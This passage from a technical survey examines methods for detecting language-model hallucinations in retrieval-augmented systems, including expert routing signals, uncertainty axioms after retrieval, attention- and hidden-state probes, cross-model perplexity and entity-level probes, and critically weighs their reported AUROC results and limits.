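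Zhou and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B and the larger Mixtral-8x22B. They used 1,000 questions from PopQA, which covers people and things of varying popularity, and 300 from RGBqa, a test of retrieval-augmented models. The table shows the F1 for predicting whether the model's knowledge was sufficient. As in the tests of InnerExpert, a high F1 means that the method found most of the answerable questions with few false alarms.

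| Model and dataset | Random guess | Experts found with 50 examples | Experts found with all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x7B, PopQA | 42.0 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| 8x7B, RGBqa | 40.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| 8x22B, PopQA | 47.4 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 8x22B, RGBqa | 47.2 | 73.3 | 75.4 |

Random guessing is a weak baseline for F1. Mixtral-8x7B answered 34% of the PopQA questions correctly without retrieval, so a rule that called every question answerable would have an F1 of about 51. The experts improved on that by only about five points. Judging from the random-guess scores for the larger model, the same rule would reach about 62 on both datasets, so only the RGBqa result is much better than the rule. The relevant experts also differed between the two datasets, which suggests that they respond partly to the subject of a question. A developer might therefore have to identify them again for each use.

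The researchers also used this method to find experts that respond to document quality, by comparing prompts whose document contained the answer with prompts whose document did not. With Mixtral-8x22B, these experts identified the better document with 93% accuracy when the other was unrelated to the question. Accuracy fell to 75% when the other document was on the right subject but lacked the answer. With 50 examples, the smaller model reached only 57% on this harder task, where guessing gives 50%.

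The researchers also compared prompts with and without documents to find experts that help a model use its context. Forcing Mixtral-8x7B to use these experts more raised its accuracy from 50.7% to 52.2% on PopQA and from 89.3% to 90.7% on RGBqa, where the gain was four questions. Suppressing them lowered accuracy, but suppressing randomly chosen experts lowered it more, so the link between these experts and the use of documents is weak.

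Zhou and colleagues combined all three groups of experts in a system called Expert-RAG. It searches only if the model seems to lack the knowledge, discards documents that seem poor, and then strengthens the experts linked to context. The results for Mixtral-8x7B include PubHealth, a set of health claims, and BalanceQA, which the researchers designed so that constant retrieval does exactly as much harm as good:

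| Dataset | No retrieval | Constant retrieval | Trigger only | Full Expert-RAG | Retrieved text saved by full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | 51.9% | 54.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% | 28% |
| PopQA | 34.0% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 16% |
| RGBqa, mixed documents | 36.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% | 58.5% | 14% |
| BalanceQA | 50.0% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 51% |

The trigger provided most of the benefit, and the other two steps added little or nothing outside PubHealth. On PopQA, the system was slightly less accurate than constant retrieval. The savings are also somewhat overstated because they are based only on the text used for the final answer, even though the quality check has to process every retrieved document.

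On BalanceQA, the model can answer half the questions alone, and good documents are available for half of the others, so a perfect trigger would reach 75%. Expert-RAG's trigger achieved only about a third of the possible gain. The dataset also makes retrieval look riskier than it usually is, because it pairs half the questions that the model can answer alone with misleading documents. In the tests with Llama-3.1 on TriviaQA, always retrieving turned about a fifth of the model's correct answers wrong.

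### Experts that use the supplied text

Retrieval helps only if the model uses what the search returns. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that specialise in this. They argue that how often a router selects an expert is a poor guide to its role, because load balancing during training pushes the router to use all experts about equally. This objection applies less to Zhou and colleagues, who compare each expert's activity between two conditions, because load balancing can even out total use across experts without making each expert equally active in both conditions.

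Bai and colleagues first retrained only the router on questions that come with a passage, leaving the experts unchanged. They then took the experts that the new router selected most often. Any improvement had to come from choosing better among the existing experts.

All four models tested improved by a large margin. Each passage in NQ-Swap has had its right answer replaced with a different one, so a model has to follow the passage over what it learned in training. The share of answers that exactly matched the one in the passage rose from 28% to 76% for OLMoE and from 16% to 64% for Mixtral-8x7B. Models also improved on datasets the router had not been trained on. In the middle and later layers, the retrained models attended more to the passage, especially to the answer in it.

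Part of the gain probably comes from learning to give short answers. On SQuAD, OLMoE's exact matches rose from 27% to 81%, but its word-overlap score rose less, from 49 to 88. Before retraining, many of its answers must have contained some of the right words without matching exactly, as "The capital is Canberra" would if the reference answer were "Canberra".

The researchers also switched off the selected experts in the retrained models. Exact matches on NQ-Swap fell by 73% for OLMoE and 44% for MiniCPM, another small model. Switching off the same number of experts favoured by the original router did less damage. But the retrained models rely most on the experts their routers select most often, so removing those experts would probably do the most damage whatever their role.

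A better test is whether these experts are the right ones to train. Bai and colleagues trained only the selected experts, which cut OLMoE's trained parameters from 6.9 billion to 0.5 billion. They compared their selection with an earlier method that chooses experts using the original router. The new selection gave more exact matches in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was only 0.8 percentage points. The experts chosen using the original router were therefore nearly as useful to train.

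Training fewer parameters also preserved more of the model's other abilities. Before training on NQ-Swap, OLMoE scored 50.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Afterward, it scored 48.0 with only the router trained, 43.6 with only the selected experts trained, and 32.1 with the whole model trained.

These experts could make retrieval more effective once it is triggered, but they don't indicate when to search. Training a model to follow the passage on NQ-Swap also rewards it for repeating a false answer. If a search returned a page that named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model trained this way would be more likely to say "Sydney", even if it would have answered "Canberra" without the page.

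## Whether uncertainty signals notice bad retrieval

Suppose a model would name Canberra as Australia's capital on its own, but a search returns a page that says it is Sydney. If the model's uncertainty rises when it reads the page, a system can catch the problem and search again. If uncertainty falls, the page causes an error that the uncertainty signal won't reveal, so combining retrieval with uncertainty signals offers less protection than it seems to. SeaKR, for example, chooses the passage that leaves the model least uncertain, so it could favour the misleading page.

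### Five rules for uncertainty after retrieval

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five rules, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a passage. They assume that the passage is true and does not contradict itself. For the question about Australia's capital, suppose that one passage names Canberra and another is about Charles Darwin. The first supports the answer "Canberra" and contradicts the answer "Sydney". The second is irrelevant to both. The rules are:

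1. If the model gives the same answer with and without the passage, and the passage supports it ("Canberra" both times), uncertainty should fall.
2. If the answer stays the same but the passage contradicts it ("Sydney" both times), uncertainty should rise.
3. If the model switches from an answer that the passage contradicts to one that it supports ("Sydney", then "Canberra"), uncertainty should fall.
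4. If the model switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one ("Canberra", then "Sydney"), uncertainty should rise.
5. If the passage is irrelevant and the answer stays the same, uncertainty should stay about the same.

The researchers tested seven uncertainty measures on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, using about 3,000 questions from each of NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA. Four of the measures use token probabilities: semantic entropy, predictive entropy (which ignores meaning), and a version of each that gives more weight to the words that matter most. The other three compare only the text of ten sampled answers.

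In the main test, Soudani and colleagues sorted the questions using the known correct answers, without inspecting the passages. Rule 4 therefore covers every question that the model got right without retrieval and wrong with it. Some of these errors may come from misleading passages, even though the rules formally assume true ones. The table shows average semantic entropy for Llama2 before and after retrieval with Contriever, a common search method. The last row uses random documents instead.

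| Rule and case | Should | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right both times | Fall | 4.76 → 3.91 | 3.66 → 3.42 | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| 2. Same wrong answer | Rise | 5.52 → 4.85 | 4.67 → 4.29 | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| 3. Wrong, then right | Fall | 5.46 → 3.59 | 4.97 → 3.47 | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| 4. Right, then wrong | Rise | 4.90 → 4.44 | 4.16 → 4.27 | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| 5. Same answer, random document | Stay the same | 5.25 → 5.47 | 3.86 → 4.16 | 3.90 → 4.32 |

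These values are higher than those in the earlier semantic entropy examples because this version averages the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities without first rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

Semantic entropy fell in five of the six cases where it should have risen, and the small rise on TriviaQA was not statistically significant. The other measures also mostly followed rules 1 and 3 and broke rules 2 and 4. A second test used a program to judge whether the passage contradicted the answer. In the rule 4 cases, Llama2's semantic entropy fell from 5.48 to 4.68 on NQ-open with a keyword search.

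There were exceptions. On TriviaQA, Llama2's predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when a right answer became wrong, as rule 4 requires. A measure passed rule 5 if its change was not statistically significant. All seven measures passed for Mistral on PopQA, but one rose from 0.06 to 0.36, so there were probably too few cases to detect a change.

Semantic entropy on NQ-open fell from 5.57 to 4.84 even when the researchers supplied the document known to contain the right answer, so a lack of useful passages can't explain that result. Rule 2 may still seem too strict for a test that doesn't inspect the passage, because a model has no reason to become less sure of its wrong answer when a search finds nothing useful.

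### Lower uncertainty and useful rankings

The rules compare uncertainty about the same question before and after retrieval. A detector has to compare different answers, all written with retrieved passages, and it can still rank them correctly even if retrieval lowers every score. In the table, wrong answers written with passages have higher average uncertainty scores than right ones. Across all the questions, semantic entropy for Llama2 with Contriever had an AUROC of 0.67 on NQ-open, 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on PopQA, which is modest but well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

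The fall in uncertainty is a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. On NQ-open, the answers that became wrong after retrieval averaged 4.44, lower than the pre-retrieval average of 4.76 for the answers in the first row. A developer who set the threshold using answers written without passages would therefore accept many answers that retrieval had made wrong, so the threshold has to be set using answers written with retrieval.

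Part of the fall may also come from the instructions, which limited the answer to ten tokens only when the prompt included a passage. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so the limit alone could reduce measured uncertainty.

The random documents came with the same limit, so they help separate the two effects. On PopQA, Llama2's average semantic entropy was 4.86 without a document, 4.37 with a random one and 3.19 with the correct one, so most of the fall depended on what the document contained. For Mistral, the averages were 5.66, 3.73 and 3.26, so a random document produced about 80% of the fall. With Mistral, a system that took low uncertainty as confirmation of a good search would often accept passages that had nothing to do with the question.

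### A correction that checks the passage

Soudani and colleagues propose multiplying the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on whether the passage supports the answer:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − a) × uncertainty

a = 0.05 × similarity of the two answers + 0.05 × support for the old answer + 0.90 × support for the new answer

The old answer is the one the model gives without the passage. Similarity and support range from 0 to 1. The best version measures support with MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a text backs a claim.

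Suppose the passage names Canberra. If the model answers "Canberra" both times, a is 1 and the factor is 0.2, so an uncertainty of 4.4 would become 0.88. If it switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney", a is 0.05 and the factor is 1.15, so the same uncertainty would become 5.06.

This correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-open, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The gains for Mistral were smaller, and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell by 0.01. For Llama2 on NQ-open, the corrected score followed rule 1 in 88% of cases and rule 3 in 92%, but it still broke rules 2 and 4 in more than half of cases. Uncertainty rose in 47% of rule 4 cases, up from 36%, and in 33% of rule 2 cases, down from 34%.

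The researchers take the joint improvement as evidence that the rules are sound. However, they chose the weights by searching for values that both satisfied the rules and raised AUROC on separate validation questions, so the joint improvement is unsurprising.

Support for the new answer has by far the largest weight, so the correction works mainly by checking the answer against its source. Like other such checks, it can fail when the source is false. If a page falsely names Sydney and the model switches to "Sydney", the factor is 0.3, and the error looks much safer than before. The support judge can also be wrong about true passages. In tests reported by *RAGognizer* (2026), which presents a detector built into the language model, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of questions with passages but only 0.63 on the questions in RAGTruth.

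### Predicting whether a passage will help

A system can also estimate the risk of error from the passages themselves, before the model answers. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to do this:

1. For each training question, they retrieved five passages and had the main model answer with each passage separately.
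2. A larger language model judged whether each answer was right (1 or 0), and a classifier estimated how strongly the passage supported the answer (0 to 1). The average of the two is the passage's utility.
3. They trained the small model, based on the text encoder BERT, to predict from the question and passage which passages have higher utility and whether the main model will answer correctly.
4. For a new question, the small model scores every retrieved passage. The highest score becomes the estimate of how safe the answer is.

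If the model reads a passage that names Canberra and answers correctly with a support score of 0.9, the passage's utility is 0.95. If a passage about Melbourne's old parliament leads the model to answer "Melbourne" with a support score of 0.6, its utility is 0.3. A passage that doesn't name the capital can still get a utility of at least 0.5 if the model answers "Canberra" after reading it. Utility therefore measures whether a passage helps this particular model, not whether it contains the answer.

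Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared the method with perplexity, semantic entropy and p(true). For p(true), the model reads ten of its own sampled answers and 20 worked examples, then gives the probability that its main answer is true. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, always with five retrieved passages, were:

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD | PopQA | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
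| Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| p(true) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

RefuNQ contains questions about things that don't exist, so no search can find a useful passage. Semantic entropy was close to chance on this dataset, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.61 across three models, while passage utility scored 0.80 to 0.82. This suggests that models often answer consistently even when the passages are useless, and that a small model that reads the passages can detect many of these cases. On the other five datasets, p(true) and passage utility both averaged about 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, but passage utility needs far less computation because it only runs a small model once per passage.

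The comparison favours passage utility somewhat, because the researchers trained it separately for each question set and model, while semantic entropy needs no training. They also counted refusals as wrong answers. A refusal is the right response when no passage helps, so some of the errors that passage utility predicts would do no harm.

The method did improve the accuracy of a system's answers. On average across the question sets, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 68% right when it answered only the 80% of questions that passage utility rated safest. The 27-billion-parameter version got 65% right when it answered every question and 74% when it skipped the riskiest 20%.

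Taking the highest score ignores conflicts between passages. If one passage names Canberra and four name Sydney, the correct passage alone determines the estimate, even though the other four may mislead the model. The estimate also does not depend on the answer, so it would be the same whether the model wrote "Canberra" or "Sydney". A false page is even harder to handle, because the small model would have to recognise from the text that the page is likely to produce an error.

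### Separating the passage from memory

All seven measures in the study by Soudani and colleagues are output-side signals, so the results do not establish how signals from hidden states behave. Some internal signals probably have the same fault. If a semantic entropy probe is accurate, its estimate would also fall when a passage misleads the model, and the EigenScore should fall if a page leads the model to write "Sydney" every time. A probe trained on correctness might do better.

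Other internal methods measure how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on what it learned in training. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use attention. A transformer layer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. For each head, they average the weight on the tokens of the supplied text and the weight on the tokens that the model has already written:

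lookback ratio = average weight on supplied text / (average weight on supplied text + average weight on new text)

If an attention head gives 100 tokens of supplied text a total weight of 0.6 and 20 new tokens a total of 0.4, the average weights per token are 0.006 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02), or about 0.23. A linear classifier combines the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat to estimate whether a piece of text is hallucinated.

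This study did use live answers. The researchers had the model write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions, always with a passage, and GPT-4o then marked the unsupported parts. They compared the ratios with a probe on the hidden states of layer 28. In the easier setting, the detector judged parts of the text that GPT-4o had already marked out. In the more realistic one, it judged every stretch of eight tokens. The AUROCs were:

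| Setting and signal | Questions | Summaries | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked parts, lookback ratio | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Marked parts, hidden states | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Eight tokens, lookback ratio | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Eight tokens, hidden states | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The last two columns give results for training on one task and testing on the other. On eight-token spans, hidden states did better than the lookback ratio on the training task but worse on the new one. The lookback ratio transferred better, but its score still fell by about 0.2.

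The ratio is also uninformative for the first token of an answer. *LEMON* (2026), which describes the same measure, sets the average weight on new text to zero for that token because the model has written nothing yet. This makes the ratio always 1, so it cannot help judge a one-token answer.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) measures the two influences separately. To compute the external context score, it averages the final hidden states of the 10% of passage tokens that an attention head attends to most, then takes the cosine similarity between that average and the current token's hidden state. A low score suggests that the model has not used the passage's content in its answer.

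The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden state into token probabilities before and after the network's update and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. A high score suggests that the network has added information that the model learned in training. ReDeEP adds up these scores for selected late layers and subtracts the context scores of selected heads:

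hallucination score = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on supported responses than on hallucinated ones. The heads had often attended to the right text, but the model lost the information before producing the answer. Disturbing the selected heads or strengthening the selected feed-forward networks left the model worse at predicting supported responses than doing the same to other components did. This suggests that the selected components affect the answer and do not just reflect it.

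ReDeEP's best AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.75 for Llama2-7B, 0.82 for Llama2-13B and 0.75 for Llama3-8B. SAPLMA scored 0.70, 0.80 and 0.71, whereas in *PARALLAX* it scored near chance on RAGTruth. Both methods were tested on responses and labels that came with the dataset, not on live answers. This may matter because *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested ReDeEP on a new benchmark, suggests that the 13-billion-parameter version's knowledge score is less informative on text that other models wrote.

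High scores on RAGTruth may also partly reflect the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) gives hallucination rates for RAGTruth's three tasks. Llama2-13B's rate was 95% when describing structured data, 40% when answering questions and 31% when summarising news. If the tasks are equally common, ranking responses by task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.79 for Llama2-13B and about 0.69 for Llama2-7B. ReDeEP's AUROC is 0.03 to 0.06 higher, so it may add only a little to knowing which task the model was doing.

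Later papers report higher scores on the same benchmark. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a detector on features from sparse autoencoders and reports AUROCs above 0.80 for both Llama2 models. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate model read each response and combines 18 signals from its activations. Its best AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.746 for ReDeEP with Llama2-7B, though ReDeEP had already reached 0.82 with Llama2-13B. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy to ReDeEP's two scores. Semantic entropy tends to fall when a passage misleads the model, and SEReDeEP could share that tendency.

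Chuang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both limit their methods to cases where the supplied text is correct. This limit matters more than the differences in AUROC. If a page wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital and the model copies it, attention to the page is high and the answer resembles it, so both methods should rate the answer as safe. If the model ignores the page and answers "Canberra" from memory, both should rate the answer as suspicious. Both methods measure whether an answer follows its source, so they can help find unsupported claims but can't detect a false source.

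### A test with right, wrong and irrelevant passages

To find out whether internal signals can guard against bad retrieval, researchers could have a model answer the same questions with a correct passage, a false one and an irrelevant one. The model would need to write its own answers, and the researchers would need to label each one for whether it is true and whether the passage supports it. If a passage says that Australia's capital is Sydney, the answer "Sydney" is supported but false, while "Canberra" is true but unsupported. On answers like these, a detector that perfectly identified unsupported answers would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting lack of support and 0 for detecting falsehood.

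Researchers would also have to score each kind of passage separately. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognising irrelevant passages, which produce more errors, just as a detector in InnerExpert's tests could score well by recognising that the passage was missing. *RAGognizer* partly does this by reporting separate results for passages that agree with what the model learned in training and passages that don't. But what the model learned may be wrong, so a passage that agrees with it may still be false. Zhou and colleagues' routing signals partly distinguished documents that contained the answer from related ones that did not.

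The most important result would be the AUROC for truth when every retrieved passage is false. If a probe on hidden states scored well above 0.5, including on questions unlike its training data, the model would still hold usable information about the right answer after reading the wrong one, and a system could use the probe to reject a bad page. If the probe scored close to 0.5 or below, the system would have to compare the page with other sources.

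## Which errors each approach catches, and at what cost

A false page is only one way for an answer to go wrong. Which check can find an error depends largely on where the error comes from:

- **Unknown fact:** the model guesses, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for Kalai's birthday.
- **Confident error:** the model learned something false and names Sydney as Australia's capital every time.
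- **Changed fact:** the model gives an interest rate that was right when it was trained.
- **False source:** the model faithfully repeats a page that names Sydney.
- **Misread source:** the passage says that parliament moved from Melbourne, but the model writes "Sydney".

The table sets out what each approach can do about these errors, with the closest available measurements:

| Error | Signals from the model | Check against sources | Measured |
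|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | Often catch it, because the answers vary | Catches it if a source has the fact | AUROC 0.81–0.93 for probes, 0.86–0.89 for token probability |
| Confident error | Uncertainty is low; a probe may catch some | Catches it if a source has the fact | AUROC 0.57–0.69 for probes, 0.46–0.49 for token probability |
| Changed fact | Mostly miss it | Catches it if the source is current | FACTS Search leaves out questions likely to change soon |
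| False source | Mostly miss it | Misses it unless the system consults another source | Semantic entropy fell on two of three question sets when retrieval made right answers wrong |
| Misread source | Catch some, by tracking how the model uses the passage | Catches it by comparing the answer with the passage | AUROC 0.75–0.82 for ReDeEP, 0.63–0.83 for MiniCheck |

The figures in the first two rows come from Cheang and colleagues. Their categories match these rows only roughly, because they sorted wrong answers by how much each answer depended on the subject, not by how confident the model was.

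No signal inside a model can reflect a change that happened after its training. A probe might still learn that models often get interest rates wrong, which would be a good reason to search.

Comparing the model's answers before and after retrieval can help catch a false source. If the model answers "Canberra" before the search and "Sydney" after it, the source may be false. This check requires generating one extra answer. But in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues on CRAG, retrieval corrected more answers than it spoiled, so a switch is a reason to consult another source rather than return to the first answer.

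Misreading a source is the only error that both approaches can check for without another search, since the passage is already available. The two sets of figures in the last row don't show which approach is better, because they come from different test sets and different parts of RAGTruth.

### Confident errors

A model can be confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer, or it can give a wrong answer confidently although it has the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how often the second happens. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions with seven models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and proceeded in three steps:

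1. They asked each question several times and kept those that the model consistently answered correctly.
2. They asked again in a different setting. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students take a test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank.
3. They counted a wrong answer as certain if its score was above a threshold. They set the threshold to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it.

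They repeated the third step with three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. With the child's questions, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so this training seems to make these errors harder to detect. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as the version with nine billion, or slightly more so.

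Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a system could avoid these errors by declining to answer when uncertainty was high. Agreement between samples missed the most errors. Token probability and predictive entropy missed fewer, but they still missed a notable share.

Any imperfect detector misses some errors, so the 10–40% could be ordinary noise. The researchers reply that some questions produced high-certainty errors in both settings. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Llama-3.1-8B made a high-certainty error in at least one setting, 27% had one in both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. This overlap shows that the errors are not random, but it doesn't prove that they have a distinct cause. A model may be more certain about some subjects than others, whether it is right or wrong, and that would also produce an overlap.

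The percentages cover only questions that the model could answer, in settings chosen to make it fail, so they are not shares of all hallucinations. The study leaves out cases where the model has learned only the wrong answer, such as "Sydney". The results of Cheang and colleagues are the better guide to those errors.

All the signals in this experiment come from the model's output, so a probe might do better. The final version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* introduces a probe-based method that outperforms existing methods on these errors. *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations* also finds that methods with good average results fail disproportionately on these errors, and that a probe designed for them does better. It reports that activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs, reduced hallucinations only when the model had the right answer. A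 follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), argues for sorting hallucinations by the model's knowledge and certainty, since different kinds may need different remedies.

### Disagreement between models

A second model may not share the first one's misconception. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds the words. The second model doesn't write anything. For an answer of T tokens, the score is:

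cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p), where p is the second model's probability for each token of the answer

If the second model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.02 as a one-token answer, the score is 1/0.02 = 50. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, the score is 1.25. The same pass also produces cross-model entropy, the second model's average token entropy over the answer. This score measures whether the second model is unsure at each token position, whatever the first model wrote there.

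In tests on pairs drawn from seven small open models, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own token entropy. In one pair, OLMo-7B's entropy predicted its errors no better than chance (0.50), while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers reached 0.90. But on TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score.

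For pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, Gorbett and Jana also compared other methods:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | Second model reads the answer |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 | Second model reads the answer |
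| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Second model reads the answer |
| Comparing with the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Second model writes an answer |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | First model writes ten more answers |

Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers did better than either cross-model score on all four tests. The difference is small except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the second model has to write out its working. Writing a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question takes barely more compute than reading one. Cross-model perplexity is therefore most useful for answers long enough to take a lot of compute to write, but whose errors show up in a few words.

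The method fails when both models have the same gap. On TriviaQA with a passage, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were almost equally accurate, and Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 for predicting Mistral's errors, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. This limits how well a second model can catch common misconceptions, because models trained on similar web pages can learn the same ones and, as Ashuach and colleagues found, tend to fail on the same questions. A second model given the same false page is also likely to assign "Sydney" a high probability.

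Gorbett and Jana present the scores as a remedy for confident errors, but their AUROCs cover all errors. Their closest test of confident errors is on questions that only the first model got wrong, where the average perplexity rose steeply. The first model may still have had low confidence in many of those answers.

They also suggest that the second model need not be more capable, since the difference in accuracy had no clear effect on the MMLU results. But the second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, and 15 points more accurate in the pair that reached 0.90. On TriviaQA, a more accurate second model helped.

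### Probes trained on search results

Retrieval can supply the labels for a detector that then works without retrieval. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for long answers, which mix true and false details, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because each has a definite place in the text and a probe can flag it as the model writes it.

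To make the labels, the researchers had models write detailed answers to thousands of questions about history, science, law and other subjects. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on hidden states near the end of the model to score every token. Most tokens in a wrong entity are often harmless; in "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. The training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the highest-rated token in each entity. A false entity needs only one high score, while all the scores in a true entity must be low. A second version also trains adapters, which are small sets of weights added inside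 the language model. This version detects more errors but can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a penalty that keeps the model's output close to the original.

The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (medical answers) | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
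| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The training data contained no medical answers from HealthBench and no mathematics from MATH, so the probes generalized to new material better than many earlier ones. Their lead was largest on long answers. On short answers, it depended on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, token entropy (0.94) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.92). Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

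These results also suggest that a probe can catch some confident errors. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated entities and token entropy caught 30%. So at least 42% of the hallucinated entities were caught by the probe but missed by token entropy. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning that certain kinds of entity, such as citations, are often false.

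The scores depend on how good the labels are. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with the labels on 84% of them. In another test, Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into passages based on Wikipedia, and the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 20 of 100 entities were false, the process would flag about 16 of them along with 13 true ones. The AUROC measures agreement with these labels, so random labelling mistakes would make the probe's score too low. But if the process regularly flags true but obscure names, the probe may have learned to do the same, which would make its score too high.

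The study can't show whether a probe or a source check is more accurate, because the source check supplied the answer key and would get a perfect score by definition. A fair comparison would need people to label the same answers independently, then score both methods against those labels.

A probe on one model can also be used to assess another model's answers. AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, although every probe did worse on text from larger models. This partly answers a question Gupta and Buscaldi left open, whether a small model can check the text of a more capable one.

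Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes ready for high-stakes settings. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model whenever a token's score was too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The probes also don't target sentences that connect real entities wrongly, such as "Parliament moved to Canberra from Sydney."

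### False alarms when most answers are right

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 30% of the answers it flags are wrong. If 500 of the answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 400 wrong answers and 50 right ones, and 89% of the answers it flags would be wrong. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. Researchers often test detectors on hard questions, where models make many errors, so flags will be less reliable in a system that is usually right.

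Longer answers produce more false alarms. If an answer contains 30 correct names and dates, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate will flag three of them on average.

A source check can sort the real alarms from the false ones. Suppose that it catches 80% of the wrong answers it examines and flags 16% of the right ones, about the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for entities. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the results for the 1,000 answers are:

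| Procedure | Answers checked by search | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 40 | 95 | 10 |
| Source check on every answer | 1,000 | 40 | 152 | 10 |
| Source check on flagged answers | 135 | 32 | 15 | 18 |

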